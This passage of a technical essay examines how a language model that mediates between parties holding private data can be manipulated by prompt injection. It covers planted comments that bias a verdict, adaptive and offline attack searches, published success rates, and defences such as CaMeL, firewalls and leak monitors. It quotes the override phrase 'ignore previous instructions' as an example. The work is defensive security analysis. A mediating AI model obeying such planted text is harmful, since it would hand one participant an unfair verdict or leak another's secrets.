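Alice could also plant text that makes the run fail only when Bob's plan is the safer one. Bob would see a malfunction and agree to try again, but Alice would know that her plan would have lost and could revise it before the next run. To prevent this, the participants have to treat a failure as one of the possible answers and agree in advance on what they will do if it happens.

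### Why integers are safe and documents aren't

Input constraints work well for the millionaires' problem. The environment can reject anything that isn't a 32-bit integer, and ten digits are too few to contain an instruction. Dates, age ranges and multiple-choice answers are similarly safe, but participants with data this simple rarely need a language model.

For documents, the constraint has to be much looser. A rule that every submission must be English prose allows any instruction written in English. A rule that it must be valid code allows instructions in comments. Removing the comments could also remove explanations that an auditor might need, and an attacker could still put instructions in variable names or in the text that the program displays. Blocking known attack phrases doesn't work either, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, as David C points out.

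The environment has to distinguish passages that describe the company's business from passages written to direct the model, which requires understanding them. A second language model could do this, but it would read the same hostile text and have the same weakness.

Some hostile text contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would not catch it. For example, a participant might write a comment falsely claiming that another system encrypts the passwords before they arrive. This could mislead the model just as it could mislead a human auditor, though the auditor could at least ask to see the other system.

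### How often injections succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models while the models were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

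These averages include many weak attempts. In another Gray Swan test, which used only very strong attacks, a single attempt against the same Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred.

Newer models do much better. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for several companies' models against 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition. The results are in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model.

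| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

A fixed list of attacks tests a model only against those attacks. Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56 per cent of the attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Shade had practised on earlier models, so practice on Opus 5 itself might have raised these figures. When a detector screened incoming text, attacks succeeded in 4 scenarios.

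When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate, 0.54 per cent of attempts, but every success came from one of the 14 scenarios. An average over many tasks can therefore hide one where attacks succeed repeatedly. A TCME performs one task with one prompt, so its participants need to know whether that task is vulnerable.

The screen test also shows how quickly models have improved. In February, VentureBeat reported that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in such a setting succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and that the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. But a newer or more expensive model isn't always safer. In Anthropic's browser test, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7 per cent against Mythos 5.

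OpenAI has built its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models were already scoring near the maximum on common robustness tests. Training rewards GPT-Red whenever it makes a defending model fail, and rewards the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share. GPT-Red had not trained on any of the scenarios. It also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut one price to 50 cents, list an expensive item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order.

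OpenAI now trains its models against these attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user would. In Anthropic's table, the same model fails within 15 attempts 20 per cent of the time, but that table covers indirect injections, in which the hostile text is in material the model processes. The tests also differ in other ways, and a model is likely to do best against the attacker it trained with.

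*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own scores for the newer GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 per cent for direct injections and 97.13 per cent for indirect ones. The indirect score, which means a failure in about one case in 35, is more relevant here because a participant's submission is material that the model processes.

These tests mostly measure whether an agent does something plainly harmful, such as sending out private data or making an unauthorised payment. None measures how easily an attacker can bias a verdict. A model can learn to recognise plainly harmful actions, but answering NO instead of YES is a normal part of the mediating model's job. Anthropic's strongest safeguards stopped every attack on Opus 5 in the browser test, but they work partly by blocking dangerous actions, which wouldn't stop a verdict the model is allowed to give. Attempts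 to bias a verdict could well succeed more often than the attacks in these tests.

### Can anyone remove the problem?

David C thinks prompt injection may well never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less access tricks into using its access on their behalf. A mediating model fits this description well because it can read every participant's data, while each participant can read only their own.

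OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Boris Cherny of Anthropic is more modest than that headline, calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Both positions can be true, because an attack can become rare without becoming impossible. Security companies are still finding attacks that work, and PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successes against leading models from every provider.

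David C recommends limiting the damage by giving a model that reads somebody's text no more access than that person has. This is sensible for an email assistant, but a TCME can't follow it. To compare two business plans, the model must read Alice's text while it has access to Bob's, which Alice isn't allowed to see.

He also advises against using a language model at all where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk. By that standard, a regulator could use the audit to decide which firms to inspect first, as long as inspectors also visit some firms that got a NO. Certifying a firm as safe because of a NO alone would be reckless.

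### Moving a score

There is less evidence about attacks on models that act as judges. In 2025, journalists found instructions to AI reviewers hidden in more than a dozen research papers posted online, usually in white or very small text. These discoveries show that some authors think such attacks are worth trying, but not how often they work.

*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a simpler judge. In its system, a language model in a TEE reads private records and issues a signed statement about their owner, such as a rating from 0 to 10 of the person's expertise in electronics based on their purchases. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. An attacker who could add any text to the purchase history could push the score as far from the correct one as they liked, at no cost.

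### False data and authenticated data

A participant can also lie. The company could submit a clean copy of its code and run a different version, and Bob could invent customers for his business plan. As in the millionaires' problem, cryptography can't detect such lies.

Breckenridge and colleagues use authenticated inputs, which come with proof of their source. The user gives a program in the TEE access to, say, a bank account. The program fetches the records over an ordinary encrypted connection, passes them to the model and signs the result together with the source. The user has no chance to edit the records, and the bank doesn't need to change anything or know about the system.

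Code needs a different check because it has no outside source, such as a bank, to confirm it. The TEE that audits the code signs the verdict along with a fingerprint of the code. When a customer later uses the service, the service's own TEE attests the fingerprint of the code it is running, and the customer checks that the two fingerprints match. A regulator could do the same, which would expose a company that submitted a clean copy for the audit but runs different code.

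Comparing fingerprints of the audited code and the running code doesn't remove a planted comment. Comments have no effect on how a program works, so the company can leave the comment in the code it runs, and the fingerprints will match. In a demonstration on a toy web server, the auditing model found a password-like key written into the code and an SQL injection vulnerability. Breckenridge and colleagues did not test the model against a hostile developer.

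They did test authenticated purchase histories, which an attacker can change only by buying things. They define a successful attack as an altered record x̂ that meets two conditions:

c(x, x̂) ≤ ε and f(x̂) ∉ f*(x̂)

Here x is the original record, c is the cost of the change and ε is the attacker's budget. The attack succeeds only if the model's answer f(x̂) falls outside f*(x̂), the set of acceptable answers for the altered record. An attacker who buys enough electronics to become an expert has therefore not fooled the model, because "expert" is now an acceptable answer.

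A search program chose the extra purchases for 100 histories of 20 transactions, worth $550 on average. Breckenridge and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest reference score from three leading models.

| Attack | Average distance from the reference scores |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 points |
| $20 of extra purchases | 1.24 points |
| $100 of extra purchases | 1.75 points |

Authentication turned a free attack with no clear limit into one that costs money and moves the score by about a point. The search was simple, so a better one might achieve more. But the distance in the table counts movement in either direction, so a buyer who wants a higher score might gain less than that. The three reference models' scores also differed from each other by one or two points.

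How much authentication helps depends on how easily someone can change the record. Buying a camera costs money, but anyone can email themselves any text for free. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest accepting only transactions older than a certain age, so that attackers would have to plan ahead. The regulator could similarly ask for the code as it stood before the audit was announced. But a business plan or an unpublished research idea often exists only in its author's files, so no independent source can supply it.

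### Practising on open weights

A TCME that runs in a TEE needs a model with open weights. Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can use those weights to prepare hostile inputs efficiently on their own machines.

Suppose the company runs the audit model on its own computer, and the model gives the company's code a 2 per cent chance of a NO. The company changes a few words in a comment and checks again. If the chance rises to 3 per cent, it keeps the change and tries another, and it can repeat this thousands of times. With a closed model behind a public service, the company might see only the word YES each time and learn nothing about how close it was to a NO. The provider could also notice thousands of nearly identical requests.

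The search in *πCreds* was similar. It ran for up to a hundred rounds, tried ten candidate changes in each, and kept the purchases that lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct score.

Anthropic considers its adaptive tests generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. Neither obstacle remains if the mediating model is open-weight. If one attempt in 200 works, the company can find it in private and submit only that one. Many tasks may still be difficult to attack, as 27 of the 40 coding scenarios withstood all 200 of Shade's attempts against Opus 5, but a company working offline can make more than 200 attempts.

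This is worse when the software always gives the same answer to the same input. That consistency makes a TCME more predictable for honest participants, but in the regulator's audit it also lets the company know the verdict before submitting anything. Alice has a harder task when she competes with Bob, because the input includes his plan, which she hasn't seen. She would have to invent many plausible plans and find text that works against most of them.

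Keeping the weights secret would make practice harder, but an attacker can still practise on an open model and hope that the attack works on the closed one. The evidence on whether attacks transfer this way is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, and none of them worked on any closed model. But Gray Swan's later benchmark consists of attacks selected because they worked on several models.

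Keeping the model secret also means that honest participants have to trust its maker instead of inspecting it themselves. With open weights, they can inspect it, but so can the attacker. The Claude and GPT models in Anthropic's table are all closed, so the low success rates there don't settle the choice in favour of open models.

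## Keeping a participant's data from acting as instructions

An output filter can't stop planted text from biasing a verdict, because a false NO looks the same as a true one. Defenders have therefore tried to keep the text from acting as an instruction. Training the model gives the weakest guarantee, and software outside the model gives the strongest. But the strongest designs protect agents that take actions, and a mediating model does a different job.

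### Training a model to rank its instructions

Chat software labels each part of a model's input with a role. The system role belongs to the model's maker, the developer role to whoever builds the application, and the user role to the person typing. Material the software fetches, such as a web page, gets the tool role. The roles are ranked in that order, and the model's maker trains it to follow the higher role when instructions conflict. In a TCME, the agreed prompt would have a high role and the participants' submissions would have the lowest.

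Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set of answers that the instructions of the i-th role allow, counting from the highest role down. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answers remain, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

A lower role can therefore narrow the choice of answers, as long as it leaves at least one that the higher roles allow. This can cause a problem in the regulator's audit. If the agreed prompt allows YES or NO and a comment in the company's code says to answer NO, a literal reading of the rule favours NO. The prompt also requires the true answer, so the model should still answer YES when that is clearly true. But when the question is vague, both answers fit the prompt, and the comment can determine which one the model gives. The participants should at least state in the prompt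 that nothing in the submissions should be treated as an instruction.

The training uses an attacking model and a defending model. The attacker receives a high-priority instruction, such as "never reveal this PIN", and writes a low-priority message meant to make the defender violate it. The attacker tries the message on the current version of the defender, a short Python program scores whether the reply is a failure, and the attacker revises the message until its budget runs out. The defender then trains on the result.

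After this training, GPT-5-Mini withstood 88.2 per cent of attacks from human testers who adapted to it, up from 63.8 per cent. Its scores on science questions did not change, but its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71 to 66 per cent. OpenAI has released the training tasks, so others could use them to train an open-weight model.

But about one attack in eight still worked, and the tasks were unlike those a mediating model would do. The team left out ambiguous tasks because a program had to be able to score every reply. No program can score answers to "which business plan is riskier?", so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to such a question.

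### Screening the submissions

An operator can also put a classifier in front of the mediating model without changing the model itself. The classifier labels each submission safe or unsafe, and ordinary software blocks the unsafe ones. Most of these classifiers are small models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks, so they need little compute and work with any mediating model.

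One advantage of screening in a TCME is that the classifier can examine each submission alone, so a rejection reveals nothing about anyone else's data. The main drawback is false alarms. A company that sells security software may have good reasons to keep examples of attacks in its code, and a strict classifier would exclude it from the audit.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Most developers of such defences had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere instead used adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. They tested twelve published defences, and the developers of most of these had claimed that almost no attacks succeeded.

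Each of their automated attacks repeatedly proposes hostile texts, scores how well each one works against the defence, and uses the scores to write better ones. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the most successful texts so far. In another, reinforcement learning updates the attacking model. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Of the twelve defences, ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and the table covers nine of those. The other two were meant to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model.

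| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the task after the data | over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on sample attacks | all |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
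| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2 per cent of the time. The attacks on the trained models worked mostly by imitating a system message. Those that got past the classifiers often looked like routine office notes, such as a policy requiring every calendar change to be logged by deleting a certain file. Adding more classifiers did not help.

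The tenth defence, Data Sentinel, matters most for a mediating model because the attacker tried to change which question the model answered. The model was told to judge whether a text was positive or negative, but the attacker got it to judge whether the text was spam, with over 80 per cent accuracy. One successful attack text described the sentiment as a clue to the "real" question. In that case the model answered "Spam" or "Normal", which an output constraint would have blocked. But an attacker could ask for the same judgement in the permitted words, as Alice did when she used "first" to mean that Bob's plan mentioned a merger.

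The attackers could use a lot of computing time, and when they attacked the classifiers, they saw a confidence score after each attempt. A participant who practises on an open-weight model would have the same advantages.

The defended models are now old, but stricter tests since then have not shown the defences to be more reliable. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained an attacking model that sees only the defended model's replies, and found that leading defences were still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes a 2026 test that ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary code, which checked replies before releasing them, leaked nothing. That filter could look for known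 secrets, but it would have nothing comparable to look for in a false verdict.

Recent models are harder to attack, but attacks still sometimes succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack tool succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the new adaptive attacker succeeded in 6 with 25 queries to the model. Defending models also did worse as the attacking model got stronger. A participant with a stronger model than the one in the TCME would therefore have an advantage, and a participant is likely to have a stronger model if the TCME is limited to open-weight models.

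### A planner that never reads the data

Developers can get a firmer guarantee from software around the model if they assume that some hostile text will succeed and limit what it can affect. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes the best-known design, CaMeL.

CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack.

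1. The planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but none of the applicants' data. It writes a short Python program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs the summary, it calls the second model, which reads the records but has no tools.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where every value came from. Before each tool call it checks a policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to see it.

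Suppose one record contains an instruction to email everything to an outside address. This may cause the second model to write a strange summary, but the program has no step that sends an email, and the planning model never receives the instruction. This protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

AgentDojo is a standard test of agents that do office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while reading planted instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in this test with comparable task performance. But on a different test, in which several agents share a professional task, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A likely reason is that the planning model has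 to write code for data it has never seen, even with a full description of each tool's output format.

They also found that the guarantee fails when one agent passes work to another. If the first agent pastes its summary into a message, the second agent's planning model treats that message, including any planted instruction, as a trusted request from its user. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains fetched data.

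| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The attacks were not very strong, since GPT-5.5 withstood all of them without any help. The case for CaMeL therefore rests more on its design than on these figures. The weakness at the boundary matters for a TCME that uses one model to clean or summarise submissions for another. If the summary goes into the second model's prompt, the hostile text goes with it.

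### Patterns and firewalls

CaMeL belongs to a wider family of designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all following the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile data can still do |
|---|---|---|
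| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
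| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads the data without tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's text once it has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

Each pattern gives up some usefulness. An agent that fixes its plan in advance, for example, can't change course when it finds something unexpected.

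Except for context minimisation, which guards against hostile text from the user, these designs assume that a trusted user gives the instructions and the data only supply facts. That assumption fails when two agents negotiate, because each has to respond to the other's requests. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* by placing two firewalls around a user's agent.

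The incoming firewall turns the other side's message into a form. A language model fills in fields such as price per night or star rating, and a program that doesn't use a language model checks every entry. The program deletes fields that aren't on the agreed list, numbers of the wrong type and options that don't exist. Names are hard to list in advance, so the program replaces them with labels. If someone names a hotel "ignore previous instructions", the user's agent receives only "hotel_3". The outgoing firewall makes the user's data less exact before the agent reads it, for instance by replacing an age with "adult".

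In travel planning with GPT-5, the two firewalls together cut successful manipulation from 55.3 to 3.3 per cent and successful extraction of private data from 88.5 to 7.8 per cent. The travel plans also improved slightly. Each firewall needs one extra model call per message, and someone has to define the form. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model derive forms with 112 to 217 fields from sample conversations.

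About three-quarters of the remaining manipulation consisted of valid offers that the user didn't need, such as extra insurance. Nothing in the form marks an offer as unwanted. False data of the right type also get through. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that the firewall may help a liar, because a made-up offer looks less suspicious without sales talk.

### The verdict has to depend on the data

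Suppose Alice and Bob use CaMeL to find out which of their business plans is riskier. Alice's plan comes first. The planning model reads only the agreed question and writes something like this:

```
verdict = reader("Which plan is riskier?", plan_A, plan_B)
release(verdict)
```

The reading model should return "first", but a passage Alice planted makes it return "second". Bob loses even though CaMeL has worked as intended. The interpreter runs the program exactly as written, the word is on the permitted list, and it goes to the right people.

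Peters-Gill and colleagues call this a data-flow attack. The hostile text leaves the planned steps unchanged but alters what the reading model returns. CaMeL defends against such attacks with the policy check before each tool call, which can stop an email agent from sending private data to a stranger.

That check doesn't help Bob. The interpreter can detect that the verdict depends on Alice's plan, but every honest verdict also depends on it, because the model has to read the plan to judge it. A policy that blocked such verdicts would block them all.

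A plan can also contain branches. In the regulator's audit, the program might send a notice if the reading model returns YES and do nothing otherwise, so a planted comment that produces a NO also decides which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because hostile data still can't add a new branch. That definition is sensible for an email agent, where most of the damage comes from new actions. But the audit's result is the choice between the two planned branches, so branch steering can change it.

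CaMeL does help when a mediating model has tools. In the regulator's audit, the model can query the company's database, and a comment in the code might cause it to skip the table that holds the passwords. With CaMeL, the plan listing the checks to run would be written before the model reads any code, so the comment couldn't remove one. But the model also couldn't follow a lead found only in the code, unless the plan allowed for it.

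Hostile data can also mislead a model without containing an instruction. Huang and colleagues, who trained small models not to leak, tested how well models decide when someone adds misleading material such as invented endorsements or false urgency. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the option that the genuine evidence supported 88 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 84 per cent of the time. Three small open-weight models did so 52 to 59 per cent of the time before training and 66 to 80 per cent after it. Some of the misses may be ordinary mistakes rather than effects of the misleading material. The models in this test also had genuine evidence to use, whereas the only evidence about Alice's plan is what Alice wrote.

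### Reading each plan on its own

The map-reduce pattern is a partial remedy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to a system that ranks CVs. If one model reads all the CVs together, a candidate can hide a line in their CV telling the model to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. Under map-reduce, a separate copy of the model scores each CV and a simple program sorts the scores, so a candidate who hides instructions can raise their own score but can't lower anyone else's.

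This is a real improvement with 200 candidates and ten interviews, because a cheat takes one place and most honest candidates are unaffected. It helps much less with two business plans. Suppose the honest risk scores are 7 out of 10 for Alice and 4 for Bob. If Alice's planted text lowers her own score to 1, the program reports that Bob's plan is riskier, even though his score hasn't changed.

Having a separate copy of the model read each plan protects Bob's secrets. If one model reads both plans, Alice's text can make the verdict depend on whether Bob mentions a merger. With separate copies, neither copy reads both plans, so the verdict depends on Bob's plan only through his score. Alice can still choose her own score and learn whether Bob's is higher. She could find his exact score this way in about four runs, but a limit on the number of runs prevents that.

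The drawback of reading each participant's plan separately is that the model can't compare them directly. A 5 and a 6 from separate readings may differ only by chance, whereas a model that reads both plans could detect that one has a year's cash in reserve and the other a month's, and that both claim an exclusive contract with the same supplier. Separate readings also can't answer some questions, such as whether two research groups are working on the same problem.

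The regulator's audit has only one submission, so only the company's own files can be separated. A different copy of the model could read each file, and a program could report YES if any copy finds a violation. A planted comment would then affect only the result for its own file. But the company writes all the files and can plant a comment in each. Reading the files separately also means that no copy would see a password passed from one file to another.

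### Turning a plan into a form

The participants could also use the incoming firewall. A model reads each plan and fills in a form with entries such as months of cash in reserve, total debt and the percentage of income from the largest client. A program checks that the percentage is between 0 and 100. A second model, or a formula, then judges the plans using only the forms.

Alice's planted text can't reach the judge this way, because no field has room for a sentence. It still reaches the model that fills in the form, and can make that model enter 5 per cent for a client who provides 60. The program accepts the figure because 5 is a valid percentage. The effect is roughly the same as if Alice had written a false figure in her plan.

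A form still helps because it contains specific claims that someone could later show to be false. A plan with a planted instruction can win even if every statement in it is true. The environment could show Alice her own form before the comparison and have her sign it, which would reveal nothing about Bob. If she kept a signed copy, a court could later hold her to the figures. Some entries could also come from an outside source, such as a bank.

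Restricting data to fixed fields loses any information that has no field. For example, a reader might decide that a plan is risky because its founders seem not to understand their market, and no number captures this. A field for "other concerns" would allow free text again, and replacing that text with a label, as the firewall does with hotel names, would remove the concern along with the attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens as more fields have to hold free text.

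Alice and Bob also have to agree on the fields. If they can list every fact that matters and how much each one counts, they have more or less written down the agreed function, and a short program can do the judging. The language model then only copies facts into a form. This may be the best arrangement for many commercial questions, but it gives up the kind of judgement that made a language model attractive.

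### Asking several different models

A passage that fools one model may not fool another, so the participants could have several different models judge the plans. Suppose a planted passage has an independent 20 per cent chance of fooling each of three models, which otherwise answer correctly.

| Rule for releasing a verdict | Passage reverses the verdict | Passage prevents a verdict |
|---|---|---|
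| One model decides | 20% | 0% |
| Majority of three | 10% | 0% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 48% |

Requiring agreement makes it very hard to win by cheating, but a participant who expects to lose can still easily spoil the result and would be happy to do so. The rule therefore works only if a failure to agree has a consequence they want to avoid, such as an inspection in the regulator's audit.

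Treating the three models' chances of being fooled as independent also understates the risk, because the company in the audit can practise on all three before submitting. If one passage in 125 fools all three, a company that tries 500 different passages has about a 98 per cent chance of finding one that works. The failure of combined classifiers in *The Attacker Moves Second* suggests that adding models makes this search harder but does not stop it.

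The environment could make the search harder by choosing three models at random from a larger pool after everyone has submitted. The company would then need a passage that works on most of the pool. But the participants would have to test every model in the pool beforehand and accept that a weaker one might judge their case.

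## A prototype that filters its own output, and what its tests show

The defences described so far try to stop a participant's text from steering the mediating model. Duddu and He's prototype, the "trusted model environment", is mainly meant to stop someone from drawing private data out of the model by asking it questions. They ran it on a single server whose Intel processor and NVIDIA H100 graphics chip together provide a TEE. All the results are their own, and other groups have had only weeks to check them because the paper dates from September 2026.

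### Three tasks

Duddu and He built a test for each task from a public dataset.

- **Questions about a private document.** One participant supplies a document, and each of the others sends a question and gets their own answer. The test used 250 passages with five reading questions each.
- **Overlap by meaning.** Each participant submits a private set of texts, and everyone learns which categories appear in all the sets. If Alice has texts about a footballer and a river, and Bob has texts about a tennis player and a bridge, the answer is "athletes". The test used 250 Wikipedia abstracts in 14 categories.
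- **Retrieval from a private database.** One participant supplies a database, and the others ask questions whose answers are in a few of its records. The test used 1,000 passages and 250 questions.

The document task is less constrained than a TCME, because a questioner can ask anything and the reply is free text. The only hard limit is on the reply's length, 48 tokens for a single question. By the earlier arithmetic, 48 tokens can still carry about 800 bits, so the document's owner depends on the model and its filter to withhold private information.

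### Training against leaks

The first safeguard changes the model itself. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a few dozen layers before it picks the next token. Ordinary adversarial training searches for hostile prompts and trains the model to resist them, but it covers only the prompts it finds. Latent adversarial training instead changes the activations directly and trains the model to resist those changes. The hope is that many hostile prompts have similar effects inside the model, so that resisting those effects also covers prompts nobody has thought of.

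In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed the version of latent adversarial training that Duddu and He adapt, and used it to make chat models refuse harmful requests. Prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, succeeded 49 per cent of the time against Llama-3-8B, 14 per cent after ordinary refusal training and 7 per cent after latent adversarial training was added. Sheshadri and colleagues could still get past the training with prompts they found by hand.

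Duddu and He replace the harmful reply with private text. Their objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log(1 − P(s | x, q, h + δ)) ] + β E[ KL(P_θ ‖ P_θ₀) ]

The private document is x, the question is q, and s stands for the protected items in the document. P is the probability that the model's output discloses any of them. The inner part represents an attacker, who chooses the change δ to the activations h that makes a leak most likely. The attacker can't make δ larger than ε, because a big enough change would make any model output anything.

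The outer part then adjusts θ, the trainable weights, to make the loss small even under the worst δ. The loss −log(1 − P) is about 0.01 when the chance of a leak is 1 per cent, 0.7 when it is 50 per cent and 4.6 when it is 99 per cent, so the training concentrates on the cases where a leak is most likely. The last term measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model θ₀. Without it, the model could learn to keep secrets by becoming useless. The constant β sets how much this term counts, and Duddu and He chose 0.5.

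The objective used in training has two more terms, one that rewards safe answers when nobody is tampering with the activations and one for ordinary harmless prompts. Training changes activations at four layers and takes eight steps to find each δ. It runs for 60 rounds and adjusts only an add-on about 2 per cent of the model's size, while the original weights stay frozen.

This takes little compute by the standards of model training, and it may come to take less. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a lighter version, but tests it only on models that classify text and leaves free-text answers to future work.

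### A monitor and a paraphraser

Another language model, Qwen3-8B, checks each answer before the system sends it. This monitor looks for items on a list of protected data, including descriptions of them and hints about them. If it finds none, the system sends the answer unchanged. Otherwise, Qwen3-8B runs again as a paraphraser, rewriting the answer to remove the protected item and keep whatever answers the question. For example, if someone asks which department ordered an audit and the model replies "Finance, after Maria Lopez complained on 3 May", the paraphraser should return "Finance".

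If the software can't read the monitor's verdict, the monitor gets one more try. If that also fails, the system treats the answer as flagged. This is the right default, because a mistake then leads only to an unnecessary rewrite.

A monitor can catch paraphrases that a filter for exact strings would miss, but it still depends on a list that someone has to write. In this design the data's owner writes the list, which becomes a problem when the owner has something to hide.

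A model takes longer to produce a longer answer, so anyone who timed the response could estimate how many categories two private sets share. To prevent this, the answering model always generates a fixed number of tokens, 32 plus 16 for each question in the batch, and the software then strips the padding.

### Hiding which record the model read

A TEE encrypts memory, but the machine's owner can still watch which parts of it a program reads. Ordinary retrieval software fetches the few records most similar to the question. If it fetches the same patient's file after every question about a rare disease, the owner learns something about that patient without decrypting anything.

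One cryptographic remedy, oblivious RAM, disguises every access, with overhead that grows with the size of the database. Duddu and He instead have the model read every record, an idea they take from a 2017 system called Carousel. The model reads the records in the same order for every question, writes a short note on anything relevant in each one, and composes the answer from the notes.

With ordinary retrieval, an observer guessing among the records the program had read would pick a relevant one 63 per cent of the time. With the full scan this fell to 5 per cent, the same as blind guessing. But blind guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time only if one record in twenty is relevant, so the databases in this measurement probably held a few dozen records each.

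The number of records matters because the model needs 2 to 3 seconds for each one. At that speed, a thousand records would take between half an hour and an hour, and 100,000 would take two to four days. Duddu and He call anything beyond 100,000 prohibitive. In a separate test with 80 records, the scan added about 2,600 per cent to the time of ordinary retrieval. Several participants can share one scan, and with five of them the overhead per person fell to roughly two-fifths of that for a single participant. The lengths of the notes could also reveal which records mattered, a problem Duddu and He leave for future work.

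### Signing every step

Attestation usually covers only the program and the model file. The prototype also signs a fingerprint of each private input and then ties the whole computation together:

σ_inf = Sign(Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), nonce)

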